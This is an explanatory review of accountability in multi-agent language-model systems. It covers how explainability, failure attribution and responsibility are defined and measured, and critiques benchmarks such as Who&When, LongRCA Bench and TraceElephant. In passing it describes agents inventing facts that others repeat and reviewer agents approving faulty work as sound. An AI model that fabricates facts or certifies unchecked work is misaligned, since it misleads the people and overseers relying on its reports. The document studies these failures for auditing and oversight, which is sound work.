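# Accountability in multi-agent systems built on language models: how explainability, decision attribution and responsibility are defined and measured

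## What accountability means when several language-model agents act together

A language model is a program that continues text. An agent is a language model given instructions, and usually tools such as a search engine or a terminal for running code, to work in steps toward a goal. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or hand work to one another on a shared task. Developers have built such systems for purposes such as writing software, trading, controlling industrial equipment and doing scientific research. When a system goes wrong, people outside it will want to know which agent decided what, and why, and which person or company has to answer for the result. Research on accountability in multi-agent systems tries to make these questions answerable and to measure how well they can be answered. Most of it dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it has appeared only as preprints.

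In a hypothetical example, a firm wants a program that adds a late fee to any invoice still unpaid 30 days after its due date. A planner agent turns this request into a specification but writes the rule as "30 days after the invoice date". A coder agent writes the program to that specification and passes it to a reviewer agent, which tests it and decides whether it ships. The reviewer could open the firm's original request but tests the program only against the specification, so every test passes and the program goes live. A month later, the program starts charging late fees on day 31 to customers who have 60 days to pay.

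The execution trace of this run records who acted at each step, what they received and what they produced. It contains the request, the specification, the program, the test results and the approval, and nothing in it looks like an error. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often end without a hard error signal. The reviewer's lapse is ordinary too. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues drew from more than 1,600 traces of seven agent frameworks, sorts failures into 14 modes, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises it. One is "incorrect verification", in which an agent passes a faulty output as sound. This mode made up 9.1% of the failures when *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents.

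### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone that counted 113 different conceptions of accountability. Computing researchers have adopted one narrow definition from public administration. Bovens (2007) developed it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* to establish whether European Union officials answer to anyone. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify to the forum what it did, and the forum can ask questions and judge the answers. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine or a ruined reputation. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as part of the definition, because without it the actor is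 merely providing information.

Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. The late-fee firm could publish its whole trace and still be accountable to nobody if no customer, court or regulator had the standing to question it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for language-model applications, adopts Bovens's relation and, for the same reason, treats accountability as broader than model interpretability.

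In Bovens's article, the actor is a person or an organisation. Cranefield and Oren ask what a software agent would need to fill that role, and they use an imagined earthquake relief operation to show why this would be useful. A supply robot arrives hours late because it met an obstacle missing from its map. The human operator questions it, then questions a rescue robot that had blocked the direct route, then asks the supply robot why it never requested a mapping flight. It explains that robots may request such flights only when their map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. No robot had broken a rule, but the questioning leads the operator to improve this one by lowering the threshold to one hour. The example is a useful corrective to treating accountability as a search for a culprit, though it is fictional and assumes that the robots answer truthfully.

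Engineers need something more specific to build toward. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate three things that people often run together. Accountability is the goal: an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, because the system produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from that evidence. A finished audit, in their scheme, fills five slots:

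*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* its context, *ν* the verdict (comply or violate), *r* the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. Suppose the late-fee firm requires reviewers to test programs against the customer's own request, and the action under audit is a reviewer's approval. If the trace omits which files the reviewer opened, the verdict is undecidable, however much is logged elsewhere.

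Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which nearly follows from their definition of accountability. Under Bovens's definition, a regulator could hold the firm to account by fining it over the late fees, even with no trace of what the system did. But without a trustworthy record, the regulator couldn't work out which part of the system failed or check the firm's explanation. Even a perfect record makes nobody answerable if no forum ever examines it. A definition that fits both accounts would treat accountability as the possibility of establishing whether conduct met its rules and of assigning responsibility to someone who must answer for it.

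### Why, which agent, and who answers

Three measurable properties feed into accountability, and each answers a different question about the late fees.

Explainability is the extent to which someone can give the reasons for a decision, such as why a program used the wrong date, accurately and in a form that people understand. A fluent explanation may have nothing to do with what caused the decision, so accuracy has a separate term. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation identifies the factors that caused the decision.

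Decision attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents, steps or messages that produced it. Researchers call it failure attribution when they apply it to a failed run.

*Who must answer to the customers?* Responsibility mapping links the agents' actions to people and organisations.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. If asked why it counted from the invoice date, the coder might reply that it was following the specification. That answer is true and clear, but it doesn't help anyone find where the mistake began. *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in a cash machine built from two agents, one that talks to the customer and one that converts typed text into a number. When a customer types "one hundred" in words, the converting agent fails and can report only that it found a letter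 at position 0. The report is correct but useless, because the agent has no information about where the text came from. Only the agent facing the customer has the context to turn that report into an explanation someone could act on.

Attribution can succeed even when explanation fails. If the firm corrects the specification, reruns every later step and gets a working program, it has good reason to attribute the failure to the planner's message. But it still doesn't know why the planner swapped the dates. The cause could have been a misleading example in the planner's instructions, an old invoice in its memory, or chance.

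Suppose the firm knows that the planner made the swap and that a misleading example in the planner's instructions caused it. Several parties could still be accountable to the customers, including the firm itself, the vendor that supplied the planner, the contractor who wrote the example and the manager who let programs ship without a human check. The trace does not show which of them are, because that depends on contracts, law and who had agreed to do what. Cranefield and Oren distinguish forward-looking responsibility, the duty to carry out a task, from backward-looking responsibility, a causal link to its failure. Much of the technical work overlooks this distinction. An agent that helped cause a failure may still not deserve blame. The coder, for example, wrote code that contributed to the failure, but it was following its instructions.

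Responsibility mapping can also be complete without helping the firm understand what went wrong. Many companies use a chart that names one "accountable" person for every activity. A firm could put a single manager's name against everything the three agents ship and still be unable to diagnose a failure. More often, the mapping is incomplete. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not who started the task or how the add-on came to be involved.

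### Why several agents make all of this harder

In *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust, risk and security in multi-agent systems, Raza, Sapkota and colleagues point out that someone who can interpret every agent in a team may still be unable to interpret what the team does. Part of the problem is that two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, explain a single model's output in terms of its inputs. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. Applied to the coder, SHAP would presumably highlight the words "invoice date" in the specification but could not trace them further back, because the coder's inputs begin with the specification. The review finds that LIME misses dependencies between agents and that SHAP results are difficult to combine when agents work from different contexts. It lists replacements, such as provenance graphs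 that record which message fed which decision, and notes that these get hard to read at scale. The review is a survey of concepts and did not test any of the methods.

Agents can also pass errors to one another. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, describe how one agent's fabricated fact can gain credibility as others accept and repeat it, and how agents drift toward a wrong consensus even when some of them began with the right answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study of debating agents that also found that pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views. This complicates attribution because the agent that writes the final wrong answer may have had the right one earlier, and a reader who starts from the end of the trace will blame that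 agent.

The deepest difficulty is that outcomes depend on combinations of actions, and it takes a little causal vocabulary to see why. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. An intervention sets one thing to a chosen value and lets everything downstream respond as it normally would. A structural causal model writes the system down as variables, with an equation that gives each one's value from its direct causes, so that anyone can work out the effect of an intervention. For the late-fee team, let *P* = 1 if the specification has the right date, *C* = 1 if the code does, *R* = 1 if the reviewer checks the program against the original request, and *F* = 1 if a faulty program ships. The coder copies the specification, and a reviewer who checks the request catches the fault:

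*C* = *P*

*F* = (1 − *C*)(1 − *R*)

In the actual run, *P* = 0 and *R* = 0, so *C* = 0 and *F* = 1. Setting *P* to 1, an intervention written as do(*P* = 1), makes *C* = 1 and *F* = 0. The interventions do(*R* = 1) and do(*C* = 1) also give *F* = 0; in the second, the coder writes the right date despite the specification. A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success, so each of the three agents made an error that could count as decisive. Singling out one agent requires a rule for choosing among them, and that rule is a convention that can't be found in the trace.

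The problem gets worse with a second fault. Suppose the coder also got the arithmetic wrong, and let *D* = 1 if the arithmetic is right. A sound program now needs both *C* and *D*, so *F* = (1 − *C* × *D*)(1 − *R*). With *C* = 0 and *D* = 0, the system still ships a faulty program if only the specification or only the arithmetic is corrected. A better review is the only single change that would prevent the failure. The test therefore identifies only the reviewer, which introduced neither mistake, and misses the planner and the coder, which introduced them. Real failures often involve several faults like this, which is why *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets one failure have several labels.

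Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same request may yield a correct specification one time and a wrong one the next. Raza and colleagues count this randomness among the obstacles to tracing, verifying and auditing such systems. In a causal model, the randomness enters as a noise term in each equation, and a strict counterfactual changes one thing while keeping the noise the same. This is rarely possible with language models, because once a message differs, every later agent draws afresh. Researchers can come close with counterfactual replay, in which they restore a run to an earlier point, change one action and let it continue. But each replay shows only one possible outcome. If the unchanged team produces a working program six times in ten, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction had any effect. Researchers need to compare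 success rates over many replays with and without the change.

### Whether responsibility belongs to the whole system

Because of difficulties like these, Hu and colleagues argue that developers should design for and measure agreement across the whole system, rather than try to secure responsible behaviour one agent at a time. They say that even if each agent is aligned, meaning that it conforms to human intentions and ethical norms, the group can still behave irresponsibly, so human and AI moderators should oversee the whole system from design to maintenance. They point out that the order in which two agents speak can change the final plan, and they cite work in which adding more capable agents made the group perform worse. They also rate ten representative applications, from software development to disease simulation, and find no safeguards against attack in any of them.

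The late-fee team supports the main point. Each agent did roughly what it was instructed to do, and checking each one for toxicity or bias would have found nothing. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) likewise warns that a collective's behaviour can diverge a long way from the design of any agent in it, so aligning every agent is not enough. Individual faults can still be identified, however. The planner's message was a local error that correcting one line would have fixed.

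Hu and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean a system's lasting capacity to stay in agreement with human values while it meets its goals, not an obligation for someone to answer for what it did. Their claim that the whole system is responsible is therefore better taken as advice about prevention. If it meant that the whole system must answer for what happened, Bovens's forum would have nobody to question, which is the familiar problem of many hands.

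The advice may be hard to follow. Hu and colleagues grant that formally verifying an entire system of interacting models is impractical. They hope instead for protocols in which models argue a case before a lightweight verifier that inspects only a few critical steps. Such a protocol might establish that a conclusion is sound, but it would not identify whom a customer should complain to.

### Three questions for any metric

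Researchers have proposed metrics for explainability, decision attribution and responsibility. A metric can mislead if it is unreliable, if it measures something other than the property it is named after, or if guessing would score as well.

A reliable measurement comes out much the same when someone repeats it. For failure attribution the usual check is annotator agreement: several people read the same traces, each names the agent at fault, and researchers compare the answers. Raw agreement flatters, because people sometimes agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

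κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce. Say two annotators each blame the coder in 80% of traces and the planner and reviewer in 10% apiece. Chance would have them agree 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). If they in fact agree on 70%, which sounds respectable, kappa is about 0.12, barely better than luck. Replacing the people with models is no cure. *MAESTRO* gave several judge models the same final answers and the same correct answers, and they disagreed about the finer causes of failure.

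A metric is valid if it measures what its name says it measures. Nian and colleagues give an example of an invalid one, in which a log records that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The log gets a full score on a metric that counts recorded actions, yet nobody could reconstruct the action from it. They therefore pair that count with a separate measure of how many of the necessary details the log preserves. Metrics for explanations can fail in the same way. Raza and colleagues list explanation coverage, the share of decisions that come with an adequate explanation. If "adequate" means only that the text reads well, a system that attaches a plausible but invented explanation to every decision will score 100%, so faithfulness has to be tested separately.

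Guessing is the easiest of the three to overlook. If the coder is at fault in 60% of a benchmark's traces, a method that always names the coder reaches 60% accuracy without reading them. Similarly, if faults cluster near the start of traces, a method that always names the first step will do well. A guess that uses only a step's place in the trace is called a positional baseline, and an accuracy figure means little until it is compared with one. Such a guess is also perfectly reliable, in the sense that it returns the same answer every time.

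## A benchmark that names one agent and one step as the cause of a failure

Who&When is a set of 184 failed runs, each with a label that names one agent and one step as the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to test whether a language model could replace the developer who searches a log for the mistake. Later methods and benchmarks have largely adopted its definition of a cause, along with that definition's weaknesses.

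### The earliest mistake whose correction saves the run

The definition assumes that agents take turns, with exactly one acting at each step. A system is

*M* = ⟨*N*, *S*, *A*, *P*, *φ*⟩

where *N* is the set of agents, *S* the possible states and *A* the possible actions. The function *φ*(*t*) gives the agent that acts at step *t*, and *P* gives the probability of each next state once that agent has acted. A run is a trajectory *τ* of alternating states and actions. The outcome function *Z*(*τ*) equals 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded.

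To test whether a mistake by agent *i* at step *t* mattered, replace that one action with a correct one. Everything before step *t* stays as it was, and everything after it may change. Call the new trajectory *τ*′. An indicator Δ then marks the decisive errors:

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0, and 0 otherwise

When several errors are decisive, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest one. The label is the pair (*i*, *t*) with the smallest *t* for which Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1.

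Here is the late-fee team again, in a slightly longer invented run with steps numbered from 0, as in the benchmark.

| Step | Agent | Action | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Planner | Sends the coder to an invoice folder that does not exist | 0 |
| 1 | Coder | Searches for the invoices and finds the right folder | no mistake |
| 2 | Planner | Writes the rule as "30 days after the invoice date" | 1 |
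| 3 | Coder | Writes the program to that rule | 1 |
| 4 | Reviewer | Tests the program against the rule and approves it | 1 |

The wrong folder name was a mistake, but correcting it would not have prevented the failure, because the planner would still have confused the two dates at step 2. The other three errors are all decisive, and the planner made the earliest one, so the label is planner, step 2.

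This convention is reasonable for debugging because it directs the developer to the point where the run first went wrong. It is less suited to accountability. A reviewer agent whose only job is to catch other agents' mistakes will rarely be named as the cause, because another agent has usually made a mistake before the reviewer acts.

The definition is also unclear about what changes after a correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the folder name at step 0 also corrects the date rule at step 2, so the run succeeds. The folder name mistake then counts as decisive, and it gets the label because it comes first. On this reading, the first mistake in any trace always gets the label, however harmless it is. Zhang and colleagues can't have meant this, since they also say that some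 mistakes do not lead to failure.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the rule more sensibly, with the system running again from the corrected step. The table above follows this version, which has its own problems. Reruns vary by chance, and the definition sets no threshold for how often a correction has to work. Also, if a run contains two independent faults that no later step could have caught, it has no decisive error to label.

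### Three readers and 84 hours

The 127 systems in Who&When are less varied than their number suggests. An algorithm called CaptainAgent built 126 of them, assembling a new team for each task and running every agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. The tasks come from two existing benchmarks. GAIA contains real-world questions that require reasoning and tools, and AssistantBench contains time-consuming web tasks.

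Zhang and colleagues kept only the failures, 126 from the algorithm's teams and 58 from Magentic-One. The logs from the algorithm's teams have 5 to 10 steps, while Magentic-One's have 5 to 130. A few runs in each group involve only one agent, so there is only one possible answer to which agent caused the failure.

Three experts labelled the runs, spending 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes a run. They spent much of that time checking facts outside the log. For example, when an agent failed to find something on a website, the expert had to visit the site to see whether it was there.

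Each expert first labelled a third of the logs alone and marked the doubtful cases, which made up 15% to 30% of the total, depending on the expert. All three then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. Finally, each checked a colleague's labels and raised any objections. The process was careful, but this last check is weak evidence of reliability. The second reader could see the first one's label, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently pick the same step.

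The annotators' instructions also differ from the formula. When several agents make mistakes, annotators are supposed to choose the one whose mistake was most serious. In the late-fee run, an annotator who considers a careless approval worse than a misread date would choose the reviewer at step 4, whereas the formula gives the planner at step 2. The guideline allows "some subjectivity" and requires annotators to choose an agent even when none made an obvious mistake.

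When Who&When was labelled, no one corrected a labelled step and ran the system again. The labels therefore record what three people, after reading the logs, believed would have happened if the step had been corrected. Other researchers have since disputed some of the labels and begun to confirm diagnoses by rerunning the task, but every score on Who&When still measures agreement with those three people.

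### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods of getting a language model to find the culprit.

With the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. With the step-by-step method, it reads the log one entry at a time, checks whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the task, and stops at the first such error it finds. With binary search, it predicts which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

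On the late-fee run, step-by-step could easily stop at step 0, because a missing folder looks like an error and the model hasn't yet been shown the later steps where the coder recovers. If binary search chooses the wrong half of the log, it can't go back. All-at-once gives the model the whole log, but the relevant line is easy to miss when the log is long.

The methods also differ in how much text the model has to read. Let *C* be the length of the question and instructions, *T* the average length of a log entry and *n* the number of entries. With all-at-once, the model reads *C* + *nT*. With step-by-step, it rereads the log so far at every step, so if it stops at the *k*-th entry it has read *kC* + *Tk*(*k* + 1)/2. For a mistake in the last entry of a 100-entry log, it reads 5,050 entries, counting repeats, instead of 100. With binary search, it rereads the question and instructions about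 log₂ *n* times but reads less than 2*nT* of log.

The benchmark has three metrics. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the method names the labelled agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the labelled step. The third metric is the share in which the step it names is within a set number of steps of the labelled one.

The headline results for GPT-4o were 53.5% agent accuracy, using the all-at-once method, and 14.2% step accuracy, using the step-by-step method. Each is an unweighted average of four scores, two for each kind of system, with and without the correct answer to the task in the prompt. Magentic-One's 58 runs together therefore count as much as the other 126.

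A random guess, averaged the same way, would get about 21% of agents and 11.6% of steps, so GPT-4o had a modest ability to name the agent and almost none to name the step. Without the correct answer, the step-by-step method did worse than guessing on the algorithm-generated runs. It found 15.3% of the labelled steps, against 19.1% for guessing, and named the right agent 26.0% of the time, against 29.1% for guessing, although Zhang and colleagues write that all their methods beat the random baseline on agents.

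Some other experiments were more encouraging. When all-at-once picked the agent and step-by-step then examined only that agent's actions, step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 7.9% to 12.3%, but this required reading nearly nine times as much text as all-at-once alone. All-at-once reached 43.1% on those runs when answers within five steps of the correct one counted as right. All three methods also correctly identified Magentic-One's web browser as the agent that most often caused its failures. That might help a developer decide which agent to fix first, but the individual diagnoses were too poor to help someone who has to account for one particular failure.

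On the longest logs, step accuracy fell to nearly zero for every method.

### What the 2026 scores compare

By 2026, several methods were finding 40% to 50% of the labelled steps. They were tested on different numbers of runs and trained on different data, so their scores can't be ranked directly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, present DuoTrace, a filter that shortens the log before a language model judges it. They trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct the steps of successful runs, so a step it reconstructs badly is probably unusual. DuoTrace keeps the most unusual fifth of the steps, along with the steps that called them or that they called, and passes these to the judge with the original question. Its best results on all 184 runs, 72.3% agent accuracy and 50.0% step accuracy, came from combining it with CORRECT,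 an earlier method that draws on a store of known error patterns. CORRECT alone reached 41.9% step accuracy, so the filter added 8.1 points.

In the algorithm-generated runs, the labelled step was among the most unusual fifth of steps 98.4% of the time. Those logs have at most ten entries, so if each entry counts as one step, that fifth is one or two steps, and choosing between them at random would find the labelled step at least 49% of the time. Oddly, five of the six judges that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested with the filter scored less than that. Either most judges choose worse than chance from the steps the filter keeps, or the network divides logs into more steps than the benchmark does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an unusual step need not be a cause, and that the filter may remove a mistake that looks normal before the judge sees it.

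ReCast, by Jin and colleagues, trains a network to rank the steps in each log from the hidden states of Qwen3.5-27B, a larger open model, without prompting that model for a judgement. Hidden states are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Averaged over three training runs, ReCast put the labelled step first in 45.4% of the algorithm-generated runs and 33.3% of the Magentic-One runs, or 41.6% overall. The paper does not report agent accuracy. The test excludes two runs whose labelled error was a tool's output, because ReCast ranks only actions that a model produced.

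ReCast's training data closely resemble the test data. Jin and colleagues generated 2,540 new runs with the same two agent systems, on tasks from the same portions of GAIA and AssistantBench that Who&When uses. A vote among three language models determined the label for about three quarters of the failed runs. A high score may therefore partly reflect training on these systems and tasks, and it doesn't show how well ReCast would work on a system absent from its training data.

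Newer models do about as well with no special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several of them with plain prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of the labelled steps in the algorithm-generated runs and 35.7% in the Magentic-One runs. The paper's percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. Ten right out of 28 is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 54%.

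| Step accuracy on Who&When (%) | Algorithm-generated | Magentic-One | All runs | Runs tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 184 | Zhang, Yin and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step | 20.4 | 7.9 | 16.5 | 184 | Zhang, Yin and colleagues |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 182 | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompting | 52.4 | 35.7 | 47.3 | about 91 | Zheng and colleagues |
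| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 58.7 | 31.0 | 50.0 | 184 | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |

The last score column counts every run equally, so it lists GPT-4o at 16.5% rather than the published 14.2%. By that measure, step accuracy has roughly tripled since 2025. Better base models probably explain a good part of the gain. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its labels.

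Which specialised method performs best depends on the runs. DuoTrace is ahead on the short logs and ReCast is slightly ahead on the long ones. FAMAS, a 2025 method that replays runs and ranks suspicious actions statistically, beats both on the Magentic-One runs with 41.4%, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, but scores only 23.8% on the rest.

### Logs of 145 steps

Half the runs in Who&When have ten steps or fewer. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. The tasks include repairing software, planning trips and using websites. In a typical run, the agents continued for 48 steps after the labelled mistake.

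Their definition addresses some of the problems described above. The cause is the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that nobody repairs before the end, which rules out the late-fee team's missing folder. If an instruction contains the error and the recipient carries it out, the step containing the instruction is labeled the cause. Methods identify the responsible role and the step separately, because the role responsible for a failure may not be the one that wrote the faulty entry.

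With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the three original methods and two later ones found between 2.8% and 13.2% of the labelled steps, compared with 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When. Zhang, Feng and colleagues then built their own method, RCTA, which summarises the log in segments, uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps, and goes back to the original text of each. Where the log records an earlier instruction to the agent concerned, RCTA adds it so that the model can judge whether the agent inherited the error or introduced it. RCTA raised step accuracy to 24.1%, compared with 41.8% on Who&When.

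Length may not explain the whole drop, because the tasks and the teams also differ. Within LongRCA Bench, RCTA does best on the shortest runs (34.8% for up to 63 steps), but on longer runs its accuracy varies between 18.5% and 23.6% with no steady decline. Stronger models help a little. On a fixed sample of 200 runs, RCTA scored 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

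RCTA's agent accuracy is 51.1%. Always naming the role most often at fault in each of the five task sources, without reading any log, scores 40.3%, a comparison that benchmark papers often omit. This baseline has an advantage because Zhang, Feng and colleagues took the frequencies from the test data, but it leaves only about 11 points that might come from reading the trace.

This benchmark also measured how far independent annotators agree, which Who&When's procedure could not do. Twenty-two computer science graduate students labelled the runs, and 294 of the runs had more than one annotator. Pairs of annotators chose the same role 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs it reviewed, so the final labels should be better than any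 one student's. Still, because trained people reading the whole log often disagree on the step, a method that scores 24% may be closer to a competent human than to a perfect score, and some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible.

### Whether the answer is there but unstated

Zheng and colleagues propose another explanation for low scores. A model may encode the right step internally but fail to name it. They call this the "knows-but-won't-say" gap, though nothing in their experiments suggests that a model withholds the answer on purpose.

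They tested seven small open models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, by training linear probes. A probe is a very simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states. For each step in a log, Zheng and colleagues took the hidden state *x* at the step's last token and computed a score

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

fitting the weights *w* and the constant *b* on runs whose labelled step they knew. On a new run, the step with the highest score is the probe's answer. Probes beat every kind of prompting on step accuracy, for all seven models and on both halves of Who&When. With Qwen 7B, the best prompt found 14.3% of the labelled steps in the algorithm-generated runs and the probe found 47.6%.

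Zheng and colleagues then tried to get the model itself to give the better answer, with a technique they call grafting. Transformers contain many attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. On the training runs, the researchers looked for one group of heads that attend mostly to the labelled step and a second group that most strongly influence which step number the model outputs. On a new run, a vote across the first group selects a step, and the graft pushes the second group's activity toward that step's number. This improved step accuracy over the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and data. For example, Qwen 0.5B went from 23.8% to 38.1% on the algorithm-generated runs. Agent accuracy didn't always improve. For Qwen 7B on the Magentic-One runs, it was half that of the best prompt.

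The results are consistent with a hidden answer but don't establish one. The probe was trained on labelled examples, which gives it an advantage over the prompted model. It could also score well by using features that correlate with the labels, such as a step's position in the log or which agent is speaking, without any information about the mistake itself. The heads that vote in a graft have the same weakness, because Zheng and colleagues chose them for matching the labels. One test would be to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the same runs but given only each step's position and agent.

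Zheng and colleagues also argue that bigger models are not consistently better at the task, so size alone won't close the gap. This holds among the small models, some of which score below random guessing when prompted, but not across the paper's full results. In the Magentic-One runs, the five commercial models they prompted found between 25.0% and 39.3% of the labelled steps, while no small model found more than 10.7% with the same kind of prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra's plain answers were more accurate than any of the probes on either half of the data. Whether commercial models have a similar gap is unknown, because outsiders can't read their hidden states.

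## Two newer benchmarks and two audits that tested the labels

A score on Who&When or LongRCA Bench measures how often a method's answer matches the label. Four papers from 2026 examine the labels. TraceElephant and MP-Bench are new benchmarks with different rules for assigning blame, and two audits from October looked for ways to score well without working out what went wrong.

### Whether the author or the checker gets the label

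*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs. CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, the two systems used in Who&When, produced 176 of them. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, so failures in those runs are attributed to parts of one program, such as its planning and tool-use modules.

In TraceElephant, the decisive step is the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. Let *h*ₜ be the run up to and including step *t*, and let *Z* equal 1 for a failed run, as in the Who&When definition. The decisive step *d* is then

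*d* = min { *t* : *Z*(*h*ₜ, *c*) = 1 for every possible continuation *c* }

and the agent acting at step *d* gets the label.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with an agent that invents a fact and a verifier that should catch the invention two steps later but lets it through, so the run fails. The earliest-error rule of Who&When assigns the label to the agent that invented the fact, whereas TraceElephant's rule assigns it to the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier acted.

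The failure has the same causes under both rules. The run would have succeeded if either the first agent had got the fact right or the verifier had caught the invention. Suppose the verifier had been told to check only the arithmetic. Every output in the run could be the same, yet the label would go back to the agent that invented the fact, because a later agent takes over the blame only if it was "explicitly responsible for checking and correcting" the mistake. The choice between the two agents is therefore a judgement about their duties.

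The formula doesn't mention agents' duties, but annotators have to consider them to apply it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so there is always a chance that a later agent will notice a mistake and correct it, even if that isn't its job. If annotators applied the formula literally, they would hardly ever find failure inevitable before the final answer, and they would put nearly every label on one of the last steps. They therefore have to ask which later agents *should* have caught the error.

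For the late-fee team, which agent gets the label depends on what the firm told its reviewer to do. The reviewer gets it if its job was to test programs against the customer's request, and the planner gets it if the reviewer had to test them only against the specification. Cranefield and Oren call this kind of assigned duty forward-looking responsibility, and no experiment on the run would reveal it. Either label could be useful. A developer who wants better specifications should work on the planner, while one who wants to stop faulty programs from shipping, whatever the source of the fault, should work on the reviewer. A customer complaint would require examining both agents, but a benchmark with one label per run can't record that.

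### What a log of outputs leaves out

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not its instructions or exactly which earlier messages it could see. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 runs and estimated that in at least 21% of them, or about 39, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. They do not explain how they decided which runs to count.

TraceElephant used a relay between the agents and the language model to record every request and reply. The benchmark also includes metadata, which covers the task, the list of agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. Each run comes with an environment in which researchers can rerun it.

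They then removed parts of this record to see how much worse a judge would perform without them. The judge was GPT-4o, set up as an agent that could open individual steps, and it had the correct answer to each task.

| What the judge could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |

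Restoring everything raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, from 17% to 30%, and agent accuracy by 12 points. In relative terms, the gains were 76% and 22%. Chen and colleagues conclude that finding the step depends more on complete records than finding the agent does. The relative gains support that conclusion, but the gains in percentage points are almost equal.

Neither kind of information helped much without the other, probably because a judge needs to know both what an agent received and what it was supposed to do with it. This is especially important under TraceElephant's rule, since nobody can tell whether a verifier neglected its duty without reading its instructions. Some of the gain may therefore come from how the benchmark defines a cause, and the gain might be smaller under the earliest-error rule. Still, when GPT-4o read the whole log at once and saw only outputs, it found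 16% of the steps, close to its results on Who&When. Incomplete records therefore probably account for some of what looked like poor reasoning.

Rerunning steps helped a little more. When the judge could change a suspect step and see the next three, it found 33.3% of the labelled steps, up from 30.3%, a difference of about six runs.

### How far annotators agree

Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their three annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

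α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. It is closely related to Cohen's kappa but works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped some traces.

Before the annotators discussed their answers, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, which means they disagreed about steps 64% less than they would have by chance. That is respectable for a task this hard, and it seems better than the agreement among the students who labelled LongRCA Bench, whose logs were much longer. But the annotators divided the runs evenly among themselves, and only runs that at least two people labelled count towards alpha. The paper doesn't report how many such runs there were, or whether naming a neighbouring step counted as partial agreement, which alpha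 allows and which would raise the figure.

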